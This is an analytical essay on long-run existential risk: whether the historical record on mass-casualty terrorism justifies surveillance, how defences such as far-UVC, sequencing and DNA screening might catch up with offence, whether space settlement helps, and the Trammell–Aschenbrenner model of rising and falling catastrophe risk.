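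Most of the attacks used chemicals. Only 28 used a biological agent, and since 2011 every biological attack or attempt has used a toxin, a poison that can't spread from person to person. The number of events has generally fallen since about 2000, and no year after 2017 has had more than ten.

The main surges in attacks came from the campaigns of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo in the early 1990s, al-Qaeda in Iraq in 2007 and its successor, Islamic State, from 2014 to 2017. Aum pursued chemical and biological weapons. Its nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed more than a dozen people and, according to *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), paralysed the city. Bostrom notes that Aum and al-Qaeda also sought nuclear weapons and would probably have used them. So within about a decade, two well-funded organisations sought weapons of mass destruction and failed to get any that worked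 on the scale they hoped for.

Lone experts have not done much better. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people and infected 17 others. Investigators concluded that the sender had the necessary knowledge and access to advanced laboratory equipment, according to *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025). For *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, Olvera interviewed biosecurity professionals with decades of laboratory experience, who told her that biological weapons are difficult to make. She concluded that near-term AI might change this less than people think.

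Many attackers give up before anyone stops them. Binder counts 32 plots that the plotters abandoned, and in at least 12 of them the plotters went on to plan an attack with conventional weapons. He concludes that these attackers generally lack significant chemical or biological skill. The evidence for this is limited, because the researchers don't know how much schooling 393 of the 541 individuals had. Of the other 148, 54 had some postgraduate education. Low skill also doesn't always mean few deaths. Twelve criminals with no ideological motive each killed at least five people, 203 in total, and only one of the twelve was known to have an advanced education.

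The absence of catastrophes has three possible explanations: they are harder to cause than they look, the people who want to cause them are incompetent, or existing prevention works better than people realise. The Maryland data fit all three. But the first two would no longer be reassuring if a technology made destruction easy. If the third is right, the record supports preventive policing, at least in its present limited form. Binder thinks the rises and falls in foiled and abandoned plots reflect changes in enforcement.

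We also can't learn much from past failures about how much harm a successful attack would do. Ninety-nine failed attacks would be reassuring if the hundredth killed a dozen people, but they would hardly matter if it released a pathogen that killed billions.

### Whether surveillance would add to the danger

Bostrom says almost nothing about the drawbacks of stronger policing and global governance, partly because he thinks people already know them well. Hanson objects on Overcoming Bias that anyone looking for new benefits of governance should look for new harms too. He cites the lawyers' warning that "bad cases make bad law", and worries that nobody knows how to weigh unlikely disasters that call for more governance against unlikely disasters that call for less. He also suspects that governments handle extreme scenarios especially badly, and suggests studying the policy response to extreme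 nanotechnology scenarios. He would rather improve governance in general, so that people can have more of its benefits without the drawbacks.

In *World Government Risks Collective Suicide* (Overcoming Bias), Hanson offers his own extreme scenario, comparing a world government to a person whose mood changes every month and who dies the first time it turns suicidal. To live 83 years, that person needs about a thousand safe months in a row. A world government that could destroy civilisation, through deliberate suicide or another failure of judgement, would need 1.2 million to last 100,000 years. For a 90% chance of lasting that long, the risk in any one month would have to stay below about one in 11 million. In a decentralised world, Hanson says, when one power destroys itself, others take over its place and resources.

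A reader of Hanson's post objected that governments don't flip at random between sanity and madness, since elections and other safeguards slow them down. Hanson's argument has a bigger problem in the case that worries Bostrom, where a small group can kill everyone. Rivals can replace a power that destroys itself only if they survive. Decentralisation also increases the number of people who must never turn destructive. Hanson's reasoning therefore counts as much against spreading destructive power among millions of people as against putting it all in one place.

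Other critics worry more about a badly run government than a suicidal one. They argue that a surveillance agency would attract the people it was meant to stop, because a job there would give them a new way to do harm. The public might relax its other precautions. The government would probably keep the most dangerous weapons for itself, to put down rebellions, and it might become a permanent tyranny. It also wouldn't necessarily use its powers well. For example, governments already have the power to end farm subsidies that economists have long condemned, but they still pay them.

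These objections are strong reasons not to build such a system on slight evidence, but they don't show that civilisation could survive without one if technology made mass destruction easy. A critic who thinks surveillance would fail in that situation needs to propose another way to stop the attacks.

### Fewer attackers and a map of dangerous inventions

One of the two alternatives Ćirković suggests is to shrink the apocalyptic residual, the group of people who would destroy civilisation. He thinks people wrongly treat this group as fixed. His "Ye Wenjie effect" is the idea that totalitarianism radicalises a significant share of its members. It is named after an astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who watches Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution, comes to despise humanity, and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. If this idea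 is right, surveillance could reinforce itself, because heavier policing would make society more totalitarian, which would create more enemies and so seem to justify heavier policing.

Ćirković therefore wants governments to limit the spread of totalitarian regimes and movements, and to deradicalise people who have already turned. He hopes those who turned against a totalitarian regime will be easier to win back, because their opposition probably had a sound moral basis. He accepts that the residual might never reach zero, but thinks reducing it would gain time. He also suspects that even a technology that made destruction easy would need a minimum number of attackers working together.

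A novel is weak evidence for a claim about real attackers, however well it portrays one. The Maryland data offer a little indirect support, since at least 43% of the recorded attacks took place amid an active insurgency, but that is evidence about war more than about totalitarian rule. The vicious circle is also a stronger argument against mediocre surveillance than against the nearly perfect kind that Bostrom describes. If surveillance stopped half of all attempts, doubling the number of attempts would cancel its benefit, but if it stopped 99.99%, attempts would have to increase ten-thousandfold.

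The other alternative is the map of possible technologies. Ćirković compares the mapmaker to a car mechanic, who can repair a machine with tens of thousands of parts because he has a rough picture of what each group of parts does. Engineers already use expert surveys, patent analysis and simulations to forecast particular technologies, and Ćirković would combine such methods to mark the branches that lead to danger. He answers the objection that this is impossible by pointing out that Auguste Comte wrongly said the same about finding out what the stars are made of. A rough map might well help research funders decide what to avoid. But a good one would also show attackers where to look, so its makers would face Szilard's problem of explaining a danger without spreading it.

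### The yearly risk that the sceptics' view implies

None of these critics gives a yearly probability of catastrophe, and the historical record can't supply one. By the usual statistical test, thirty-five years without a civilisation-ending attack rule out only a risk above about 8% a year. The sceptics can fairly add that there have been no near misses, since the attacks in the database killed fewer than a thousand people in total, as far as anyone knows. But *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) explains why it is hard to estimate the risk more precisely. Analysts calculate this kind of risk by multiplying the number of attempts, the chance that each succeeds and the harm it would do. They can check all three against data for cyberattacks, but can observe none of them for sophisticated biological attacks.

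An invented example roughly illustrates what the sceptics might have in mind. Suppose one group each decade seriously tries to end civilisation, and each attempt has a one in 10,000 chance of success. The first row of the table shows the result. The other rows use different assumptions about how easy destruction is and how many people attempt it.

| Case | Attempts | Chance that each succeeds | Hazard rate per year | Survival over 1,000 years | Survival over 10,000 years | Survival over 100,000 years |
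|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destruction stays difficult | 1 a decade | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| Destruction becomes easier | 1 a decade | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 0.005% | practically 0 |
| Easier, but with fewer attackers | 1 a century | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |

In the first row, the risk over the next century is one in a thousand, which would make the High-tech Panopticon very hard to justify. If it had even a one in 10,000 chance each year of causing an existential catastrophe itself, it would pose about ten times as much risk over the century as the attackers.

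Over 100,000 years, though, even this low hazard rate leaves civilisation more likely to fail than to survive, and there is no good reason to expect the rate to stay the same for that long. The second row has as many attackers as the first and differs only in difficulty, but its hazard rate is a hundred times higher. Cutting the number of attackers by nine-tenths, as in the third row, reverses only part of that increase.

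Uncertainty about which row is correct matters even in the short run. Someone who gives the first row a 90% chance of being correct and the second row 10% should put next year's risk at about one in 9,000. More than nine-tenths of that risk comes from the second row.

A sceptic can accept all this and still oppose building a surveillance system now. The hazard rate may jump in some later century, but the people alive then will know far more about the weapon and how to police it, provided they get enough warning.

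## The case that prevention is a bridge until defences catch up

Some people accept that governments would need strict controls if mass destruction became easy, but expect the need to be temporary. They think the controls would have to last only until defences were good enough to make attacks survivable or easy to stop. This view assumes that the defences will eventually work and that the controls will last until they do. The second assumption is easier to believe if the wait is short.

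### Building the defence before the weapon

Bostrom calls his policy of speeding up defences and slowing down dangerous inventions "differential technological development". He argues that the order of inventions matters even if people will eventually build everything they can. If a weapon carries a serious risk every month until its countermeasure arrives, delaying the weapon by a month could be important. He uses this argument to answer scientists who say that someone else would make their discovery anyway, and adds that their work would be a waste of money if it had no effect on the date of the discovery.

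The policy works only if people can tell roughly which inventions are dangerous before they make them. In a 1955 essay, the mathematician John von Neumann doubted that they could. He thought useful and harmful techniques were so closely related that any attempt to separate them would fail within a decade. Even secrecy, he wrote, keeps military science separate from other science for perhaps five years. Clancy (2024), who quotes the essay in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, replies that a delay of a few years could now be very valuable, because AI might soon transform what defenders can do.

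Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gives a more political argument for defence in *My techno-optimism* (2023). His programme, "d/acc", covers protection against disease, physical attack, hacking and misinformation. The "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised or democratic, and "acc" stands for acceleration. Buterin likes defensive technology partly because it doesn't require a central authority to decide who is dangerous. An air filter protects everyone in a room without anyone having to identify the attacker, whereas the High-tech Panopticon requires monitoring everyone.

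In a follow-up essay in January 2025, Buterin also considered an explicitly temporary control. He suggested that if superintelligent AI seemed close and other measures looked too weak, governments might want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two, to give people time to prepare. Such a regime would be almost purely transitional, although someone would still have to decide when people had prepared enough.

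### Shulman's reasons for expecting safety

Shulman (2022), in *Comment on 'The discount rate is not zero'*, gives seven reasons for his view that existential risk will nearly vanish within a few centuries. He thinks humanity has a better than even chance of reaching such a state. He would then put the risk at about one in a million per century, leaving aside possibilities such as divine intervention. At that rate, civilisation would have a 99% chance of lasting another million years.

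He was replying to *The discount rate is not zero*, a post by a newcomer to the forum. The newcomer expects humanity to last only about another 8,200 years because old threats linger, new ones keep appearing, and dangerous technology keeps getting easier to obtain. One reader added that lingering risks grow with the number of actors. Two nuclear rivals make one pair that could go to war, but twenty make 190.

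Shulman's first item is that wealth and technology will protect people from natural disasters. This is plausible, but such protection would remove only a small part of the danger. Ord estimates natural existential risk over the next century at one in 10,000, compared with one in six for all causes.

He also expects advanced technology to protect neutral countries from nuclear winter, the cold and crop failure that could follow if smoke from burning cities blocked the sun. If those countries could grow food without sunlight, a war between great powers would be much less likely to end humanity. But this would help less in Bostrom's "easy nukes" scenario, where attackers live in every country, so no country is neutral.

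Cheap local production should help survivors rebuild, because a town that can make most of what it needs from digital designs and common materials doesn't have to wait for a global supply chain to recover. But the same machines might also make weapons. In Sotos's model, that could raise E, the number of people with the means to end civilisation.

The argument about AI is that systems with the right goals will block systems with the wrong ones. Another reader doubted that they could succeed more than 99.9% of the time, and thought rogue AI alone might carry a 1% to 5% risk of extinction per century. Over 10,000 years, a risk of 1% per century leaves a 37% chance of survival, and 5% leaves 0.6%. Shulman answered that the solar system could support trillions of AI systems for every person alive today, so a single rogue system would be hopelessly outnumbered and have no unused resources to grow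 with.

Having many defenders works well against a single rogue, but less well against a flaw they all share. If the trillions of defenders were copies of a few designs, one hidden flaw could affect most of them at once. Shulman's answer also relies on "superabundant AGI law enforcement". If safety depends on keeping that enforcement in place, this item describes a permanent regime, as does his item on AI-enforced treaties.

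The remaining items, biological defence and space settlement, need more discussion. All the items have to work well, because separate hazards add up. If the biological risk were still one in 10,000 a year, the total would be 10,000 times Shulman's figure even if every other danger had disappeared.

### When more effort favours the defender

Attackers will also benefit from better technology, so it isn't obvious why defenders should pull ahead. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) use simple models to study ground invasions and attacks on software. In these models, growing investment by both sides favours the attacker when both are spending little and the defender when both are spending a lot. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling.

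A stripped-down version of the software case shows why. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and the attacker and the defender search for them independently with equal skill. The defender repairs every flaw it finds, so the attacker can use only those that the defender has missed. If each side finds a share *p* of the flaws, the expected number of usable flaws is

$$100\,p\,(1-p)$$

| Share of flaws each side finds | Usable flaws, on average | Chance of at least one |
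|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 63% |
| 10% | 9 | 99.99% |
| 50% | 25 | practically 100% |
| 90% | 9 | 99.99% |
| 99% | 1 | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 10% |

At first, extra effort mostly helps the attacker, who finds flaws that nobody has repaired. Once each side is finding more than half of the flaws, the defender's repairs remove usable flaws faster than the attacker can find new ones. But an attacker who needs only one flaw still has a better than 99% chance of success until each side is finding more than 95% of them, so the defender's position could look hopeless until quite late.

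This fits the transitional view well, since controls would be most valuable in the middle of the table and much less valuable at the bottom. The result holds only if there are a limited number of flaws, repairs can remove them, and the defender keeps up with the attacker's spending. Some weapons may not work like this. If nothing can protect a city from a nuclear explosion inside it, spending more on both bombs and shelters won't eventually give the defender the advantage.

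### Defences against pathogens

Biological defence looks more promising, because it can work even if it misses many transmissions. In the earlier example with 80 attempts a year, the police had to stop all but one attempt in 80 million. Barriers against a contagious disease only have to push its reproduction number, the average number of people each carrier infects, below one. If each carrier would otherwise infect ten people, blocking slightly more than 90% of transmissions makes the outbreak shrink. The people infected at the start might still die, and an attacker could make that group very large by releasing the pathogen in many places.

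In a 2020 essay, Shulman argues that sequencing, physical barriers and robots could together contain any new pathogen. His most extreme barrier is a building modelled on the highest-security biological laboratories, which have powerful filters and sterilise whatever goes in or out. These laboratories cost about $700 to $1,200 per square foot, roughly the price of housing in San Francisco. At $1,000 per square foot, giving everyone on Earth 100 square feet would cost $800 trillion, or about seven years of world output.

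Shulman expects mass production to make such buildings several times cheaper. He thinks some rich countries could build them even with today's technology, given years of warning and an effort on the scale of the Second World War. But he doubts that any country would do this in response to a speculative danger, so his argument relies on AI and robotics making societies much richer first.

Much cheaper devices can already clean the air. Far-ultraviolet light kills microbes but barely penetrates human skin. In *Far-UVC (222 nm) efficiently inactivates an airborne pathogen in a room-sized chamber*, Eadie and colleagues (2022) kept releasing bacteria into the air of a test room. Five lamps, run within exposure limits for skin, cut the airborne bacteria by 98.4%, as much as replacing the room's air an extra 184 times an hour. Conway Morris and colleagues (2022) tested machines that combined filters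 with ultraviolet light on a hospital ward for COVID-19 patients. They found the virus in the air on all five test days before the machines ran, on none of the five days while they ran, and on four of the five days after they were switched off.

Preventing actual infections has proved harder. Shoubridge and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial of germicidal ultraviolet lamps in the shared areas of four Australian care homes, where each part of a home had the lamps on for some periods and off for others. The rate of respiratory infection was about 9% lower with the lamps on, a difference that could easily be due to chance, although a secondary analysis found about 12% fewer infections per week. Residents presumably caught many of their infections in rooms without lamps. Both reductions are far below the 90% in the example, so good results in a test chamber don't yet show that lamps could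 stop an epidemic. Defenders would probably need to protect most of the places where people share air.

Early detection would leave more time to add other measures. Sequencing all the genetic material in a sample can reveal organisms that nobody has seen before, and researchers have already done this with sewage. Shulman imagines extending it to individual buildings by testing the water that collects in air-conditioning systems, and thinks many countries will have enough sequencing capacity by 2050. If infections double every three days, detecting an outbreak when one person in 10,000 is infected, instead of one in 100, gives about 20 more days to respond.

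Those days help only if someone acts on the warning. In the Italian town of Vò, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, universal testing found that 3% of people were infected. After the authorities isolated the carriers, the figure fell to 0.3% within ten days and then to zero. Shulman notes that other places did much worse, because policy and public compliance varied widely.

He prefers detection and barriers to most biological research because they give attackers less help. If a project has a 60% chance of doing some good and a 40% chance of doing equal harm, its expected benefit is a fifth of what it would be if the good were certain. Research into every possible attack could also produce a list of the attacks that still work. Barriers can also help attackers, since better protective equipment would make it safer for a weapons programme's staff to handle pathogens.

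Screening orders for synthetic DNA could reduce the danger while these defences improve. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could supply DNA as a service, so that people would not need their own synthesis machines. Existing checks have had serious gaps. In a 2023 test led by the biologist Kevin Esvelt, 36 of 38 suppliers shipped pieces of a pandemic virus that their screening should have caught.

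Wittmann and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, tested screening software on AI-redesigned versions of 72 proteins of concern, without making any of the proteins. The software missed many of the redesigned versions at first, but after its developers updated it, it caught about 97% of those most likely to work. The update was quick and valuable, but developers will have to make more as design tools improve, and screening doesn't cover orders to suppliers that don't use it.

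### What forecasters expect

Clancy uses a forecasting tournament to ask whether biological danger will rise and then fall. The tournament had 170 participants, about half of them subject experts and half "superforecasters" with a good record on short-term questions. They debated the risks and then estimated the chance of a genetically engineered pathogen killing more than 1% of humanity within a five-year period. The experts' median forecast was 1.22% by 2030, 8% by 2050 and 10.25% by 2100. The superforecasters' figures were 0.25%, 1.5% and 4%.

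The experts' estimates imply a risk of about 0.36% a year between 2030 and 2050, falling to about 0.05% a year for the rest of the century, which looks like a short dangerous period followed by a safer one. The superforecasters' estimates imply a nearly flat risk of about 0.06% a year before 2050 and 0.05% after it. Each figure is a median across many people, so neither pattern may match what any one forecaster believed. A disaster that killed 1% of humanity would also be far from extinction.

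Even the experts' lower rate of 0.05% a year would be too high in the long run, because it implies an average wait of 2,000 years for such a pandemic. The forecasts therefore give some support to the idea that the worst danger will pass within decades, but they don't show biological risk disappearing by 2100.

Clancy mainly asks whether a philanthropist should speed up science in general, since this could bring forward both weapons and defences. Suppose the weapon would arrive in 2040 and the defence in 2050. If faster science brought both forward by five years, the gap between them would still be ten years. But if the defence depended on AI companies that the philanthropist's grants didn't affect, the weapon would arrive in 2035 and the defence still in 2050, leaving people exposed for fifteen years. At the experts' higher rate, the chance of a disaster during the gap would rise from 3.5%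 to 5.3%. Clancy also discusses the possibility that faster science would shorten the dangerous period by bringing safety closer.

### Repairing software as fast as attackers break it

Computer security is a useful test of the transitional view because defenders can copy a repair to millions of machines at almost no cost. In August 2025 the American defence research agency DARPA held the final of a two-year contest between AI systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. The finalists found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and repaired 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. The systems could therefore repair most of the flaws they found, as they must if AI is going to help defenders as much as it helps attackers.

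A repair doesn't protect people until they install it. The security company Mandiant found that the average time between the release of a repair and the first known attack on the flaw fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to five days in 2023. Installation was much slower. Verizon's 2025 *Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organisations had fully repaired only about 54% of serious flaws in the devices that connect them to the internet, such as firewalls, over the year, and that the median repair took 32 days.

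Those figures mostly date from before AI did much of the work for attackers or defenders, and both now have far more capable systems. The figures suggest that even if AI speeds up writing repairs as much as it speeds up attacks, defenders could still be behind unless it also speeds up testing and installation. Hospitals and power companies can be reluctant to restart important machines, and some old devices no longer receive repairs.

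New flaws also keep appearing, because programmers and AI systems keep writing new code. Defenders could reach the bottom row of the table for one program, then fall back to near the middle after its next major update. To keep their advantage, they would have to check new code thoroughly before anyone used it.

### What it would take to close a vulnerability for good

A vulnerability that has closed in Bostrom's sense, because protection has become affordable, may reopen. After the World Health Organization declared smallpox eradicated in 1980, countries stopped vaccinating the public, and immunity declined as new generations grew up unvaccinated. A release of the virus today would reach a far less protected population than one in 1970.

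A stricter test is whether the danger would stay away if people stopped maintaining the defence. Very few defences would pass, because filters clog, lamps burn out and pathogens change. Inherited immunity might pass, at least against a weapon that attackers couldn't redesign, and so might a physical law that made the weapon impossible.

Nielsen (2024) argues in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* that a civilisation has to solve the problem of safety "over and over and over again". He says that even a society of superintelligent machines that had replaced humanity would have to stop its members from destroying one another. He wants people to accelerate safety along with technological power, an approach he calls "coceleration".

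Nielsen also warns that some "recipes for ruin", his term for cheap and simple ways to cause catastrophe, might defeat any possible defence. One imaginary example is an easy method of making a large black hole on the Earth's surface. He considers that implausible, but worries more about machines that copy themselves and consume their surroundings. Suppressing the research that leads to such a recipe might be the only protection against it, and the suppression would then have to be permanent.

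For other dangers, much depends on who pays for the upkeep. Nielsen observes that markets supply safety well when customers can see the danger and suffer from it directly. After three crashes ruined the reputation of the first commercial jet airliner, the de Havilland Comet, rival manufacturers learned to build safer aircraft. Markets do much worse when the harm is slow or falls on everyone. Refrigerator makers replaced ammonia, which sometimes leaked and killed people, with chemicals that were safer in the kitchen but damaged the ozone layer. Phasing out those chemicals took an international treaty.

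Protection against a pandemic that may never come has the same weakness, since each buyer gets only a small part of the benefit. But clean indoor air also prevents ordinary illness, so people might keep paying for filters that reduced colds and sick leave long after they had stopped worrying about biological attack. A stockpile of protective suits, by contrast, would be easy to cut from a budget.

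A defence that needs constant upkeep resembles a permanent regime, because someone has to set standards, inspect equipment and raise money for as long as the danger lasts. But cities have depended on clean water and sewers for well over a century, and most people don't regard this as a loss of freedom. Nobody has to watch the residents or guess their intentions. The important difference from the Panopticon is that the people who run such a system have less power.

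Such defences can also be less likely to fail everywhere at once. When war wrecked water and sewage systems in Yemen, the country had more than a million suspected cholera cases by the end of 2017, but clean water kept protecting people elsewhere. A worldwide defence made of many local systems could likewise survive many local failures, though it would be less robust if every building depended on the same software or a single supplier of parts.

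The transitional view is more convincing for surveillance than for prevention as a whole. People might be able to end surveillance within decades of developing a good defence, but they might still have to maintain that defence for as long as anyone knows how to make the weapon.

### Leaving the planet

Space settlement might end the need for prevention more completely. Sagan wrote that every surviving civilisation is "obliged to become spacefaring" to stay alive. Ćirković (2019) agrees in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, arguing that the Earth's living things form a single system and that a single system is always more fragile than several. If two self-sufficient settlements each had an independent 1% chance of destruction per century, the chance of losing both in the same century would be one in 10,000. If the survivors always rebuilt the lost settlement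 before the next century began, civilisation could expect to last a hundred times as long as it would with only one.

In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad accepts that settling other planets would greatly reduce natural risks, because an asteroid is very unlikely to hit two planets in quick succession. But natural risks are a small part of the total in estimates such as Ord's. Thorstad thinks a superintelligent machine able to take over the Earth could probably also overcome a few colonists on Mars, and that people able to kill everyone on Earth with a pathogen could probably send it to another planet.

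His argument is stronger for machines than for pathogens. With present rockets, a trip to Mars takes more than six months, longer than almost any infection stays hidden, so the journey would act as a quarantine. A determined group could still place members in both settlements, or release something that survived for years without a host. The colony would also have to survive without supplies from Earth, which is much harder than keeping a few people alive on Mars with them.

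Greater distances would give better protection. A signal takes minutes or hours to travel within the solar system, but years to travel between neighbouring stars. Thorstad concedes that a civilisation spread over many light years could have years to prepare for a catastrophe approaching from elsewhere. But he expects spreading that far to take many millennia, too long to help with a danger that is supposed to pass within a few centuries.

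Settling space could also create new dangers. In *Dark Skies* (2020), the political scientist Daniel Deudney argues that large-scale expansion into space would make catastrophe more likely, partly because anyone able to move asteroids could use them as weapons. Ord has a similar worry about research into asteroid deflection. The philosopher Phil Torres argues that settlers would evolve into many species with different cultures and beliefs. Torres expects them to live in constant fear of one another and often fight, because they would have no common authority to keep the peace.

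Ćirković replies that interstellar war would rarely be worthwhile. Attackers would have to cross enormous distances, defenders could destroy whatever the attackers had come to take, and there would be billions of undefended stars to use instead. He also dismisses Torres's suggestion that someone might build a weapon able to destroy a galaxy, because pulling the Milky Way's stars apart would require converting the entire mass of more than 3,000 stars like the Sun into energy.

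These are good reasons not to expect wars of plunder. They apply less to people who want destruction for its own sake, since such people don't care whether anything is left to take. Distance would protect each settlement from most such people elsewhere, but it would still have to deal with those living in it. It might need its own policing or defences to avoid devastation, even though its failure would no longer end humanity.

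Ćirković also objects that humanity is likely to become more diverse on Earth too, so if diversity inevitably leads to war, Torres's argument would justify repressive control at home. A government that tried to keep everyone within reach of its police would have a similar motive to forbid distant settlement. Controls meant to protect humanity until it could spread out might then prevent it from doing so.

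## The case that richer societies keep buying more safety

Shulman expects people to buy sealed buildings only once they are much richer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner turn a similar expectation into an economic model, in which better technology always makes the world more dangerous unless society pays for safety. The risk of existential catastrophe still eventually falls in the model, because people who already have plenty will give up more and more consumption to stay alive.

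They call this rise and fall an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after some economists' theory that a country pollutes more as it industrialises, then cleans up once its people care more about clean air than about extra goods. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad ranks an earlier version of the argument among the best for the time of perils hypothesis. He adds that, as most people accept, the pollution curve won't turn down soon enough to prevent irresponsible environmental damage.

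### Technology, consumption and danger

The model measures technology, *A*, by how much people could consume if they gave up nothing for safety. The share of this maximum that they actually consume is *x*. If *A* is 100 and *x* is 0.9, people consume 90 and give up 10. They might spend the 10 on detecting pandemics, or lose it because the government bans a profitable but dangerous process. The hazard rate is

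$$\delta = \bar{\delta}\,A^{\alpha}x^{\beta}$$

The constant in front sets the overall level of the hazard. The exponent α determines how strongly the hazard grows with technology, and β determines how effectively sacrifices reduce it. In the simulation, α is 1, so doubling technology doubles the hazard if *x* stays the same. β is 2, so halving *x* cuts the hazard to a quarter.

The argument needs β to be larger than α. For example, let α be 1 and β be 2. If technology doubles while consumption stays the same, *x* halves. The better technology doubles the hazard, but halving *x* quarters it, so the hazard halves overall without anyone becoming poorer. If β were equal to α, spending all the gains from growth on safety would keep the hazard constant. It could fall towards zero only if consumption did too, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner regard as another way of destroying civilisation.

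An imaginary planner chooses *x* to maximize people's well-being over time, discounting future well-being. The simulation uses a discount rate of 2% a year, so well-being 200 years from now counts for about 2% as much as well-being today. The planner therefore buys safety without any special concern for the distant future.

### Why the risk rises and then falls

In a poor society, giving up consumption for safety hurts a lot and brings little benefit, because the hazard is still low and the planner values the future less. The planner does best to consume everything, so the hazard rises with technology. As the society grows richer, extra consumption matters less, people have more to lose, and the hazard becomes large enough to be worth reducing. Eventually the planner starts giving up consumption, and *x* begins to fall.

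In the model, nobody spends anything on safety before the turning point, which is unrealistic. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also try a version in which the first small sacrifices are extremely effective. Society then starts making them early, while the hazard is still rising, but the long-run result is the same.

Whether the hazard falls fast enough for civilisation to last depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people consume more. Doubling people's consumption cuts the value of an extra dollar to half its earlier level when γ is 1, and to about 35% when γ is 1.5.

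The planner keeps adjusting *x* until consuming 1% more would do as much good now as it would do harm by raising the risk:

$$C^{1-\gamma} = \beta\,\delta\,v$$

*C* is consumption, and *v* is the value of civilisation's future. The left side is the benefit of a 1% rise in consumption. The right side is the harm, because that rise increases the hazard by β% and a catastrophe would destroy all of *v*.

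If γ is above 1, the left side shrinks as people get richer, while *v* levels off because there is a ceiling on how well off anyone can be. The hazard therefore has to fall to keep the two sides equal. At a γ of 1.5, it halves each time consumption quadruples.

If γ is exactly 1, a 1% rise in consumption is always worth the same, while *v* grows steadily with time. The hazard falls as 1/*t*, which is slightly too slow to leave any chance of surviving forever. If γ is below 1, the benefit of extra consumption and the value of the future grow at the same rate, so the hazard settles at a level above zero. The table uses the simulation's values for everything except γ.

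| γ | Value of an extra dollar after consumption doubles | Hazard rate in the long run | Chance of lasting forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 71% | Settles at 0.5% a year | None |
| 1 | 50% | Falls as 1/*t* | None |
| 1.5 | 35% | Falls by 0.4% a year | Above zero |
| 2 | 25% | Falls by 0.7% a year | Above zero |

Trammell and Aschenbrenner choose 1.5 as a central estimate from macroeconomics. That is reasonable for incomes people have had so far, but it is a much stronger assumption for people thousands of times richer, who might have new and better things to buy.

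### The simulation

The simulation starts in 1949, which the authors treat as the first year a nuclear war between superpowers was possible, so the present is year 75. They set today's hazard at about 0.1% a year, to match a well-known figure from the economist Nicholas Stern, and technology grows by 2% a year. To make the graph clear, they also chose parameters that put the peak hazard around year 100, or roughly 2050, so that date is not a forecast.

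In the long run, *x* falls by 1.2% a year. Technology grows faster than that, so consumption still rises by 0.8% a year. The hazard falls by 0.4% a year, which halves it about every 173 years. Civilisation now has about a 65% chance of lasting forever.

The table shows the simulation over time. Apart from the starting values, its figures are approximations calculated from the model. The last column gives the hazard if society suddenly dropped all its safety measures.

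| Year | Share of possible consumption kept | Consumption compared with today | Yearly hazard with the measures | Yearly hazard without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 (today) | 100% | 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 100% | 1.6 times | 0.18% | 0.18% |
| 200 | 29% | 3.5 times | 0.11% | 1.3% |
| 300 | 8% | 8 times | 0.07% | 10% |
| 400 | 2.5% | 17 times | 0.045% | 72% |

In the simulation, about three-quarters of future risk comes before year 400. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use it to argue that faster growth is usually safer, because civilisation spends less time at each dangerous level of technology. The effect here is small, as a jump today to the technology of ten years from now would raise the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points.

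### Measures that tighten forever

By year 400, people live 17 times as well as people do today and face less than half the risk. But they are giving up 97.5% of what they could consume, and they can't safely stop. Without the safety measures, the hazard rate would be about 0.7 a year, which means just over a 50% chance of catastrophe within a year. A month without them would add as much risk as about 130 years with them.

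Keeping the measures at the same strength wouldn't be enough either. If society kept consuming 2.5% of its growing potential, the hazard would rise by 2% a year, and civilisation would have about a 50% chance of lasting another 170 years. The time of perils ends in this model, but the regime is permanent and has to become stricter for as long as technology advances. The model also assumes that the measures never lapse.

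These measures don't have to involve surveillance, because a dollar spent on air filters counts the same in the model as a dollar spent on police. Much of the loss might come from people choosing not to use technologies they know how to use.

They might also cost much less than the simulation implies. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate by Shulman and the philosopher Elliott Thornley that spending $400 billion over a decade would cut the decade's existential risk from 1.85% to 1.75% or less. Cutting the risk by at least 5% for about 0.06% of the world's consumption implies a β of at least 87, compared with 2 in the simulation. If β stayed at 87, *x* would halve only about every 2,000 years. Trammell and Aschenbrenner don't claim that β would stay that high, because the cheapest precautions presumably come first. A regime would still be permanent even if it were cheap.

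In another version, society protects each dangerous activity with layers of safeguards, and every extra layer cuts the remaining risk by the same proportion. The hazard then falls by 1% a year instead of 0.4%, and *x* falls much more slowly, in proportion to 1/*t*, though it still tends to zero. This version assumes that the safeguards fail independently, which might be optimistic for the same reason as with Shulman's trillions of AI defenders.

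For the regime to be transitional, technology would have to reduce the danger by itself. The main model rules this out by assuming that α is above zero, but a more general version in the appendix allows it. With a γ of 1.5, each 1% improvement in technology would have to lower the hazard by more than 0.5% even if people made no extra sacrifice, or by more than 1% a year at 2% growth. The planner could then relax the measures and eventually return to consuming everything. If the hazard fell more slowly, people would keep giving up a larger share of their consumption, because their wealth would make extra safety more attractive than extra consumption. These figures are a rough guide to how fast defences would have to improve, and the model doesn't settle whether they will.

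Growth also has to continue. If technology stopped improving in year 1000, the hazard would stay at about one in 25,000 a year, and civilisation would have less than a 2% chance of surviving another 100,000 years. Even growth that slows gradually may not be enough. With these parameters, technology has to grow faster than the fifth power of time for civilisation to have any chance of lasting forever.

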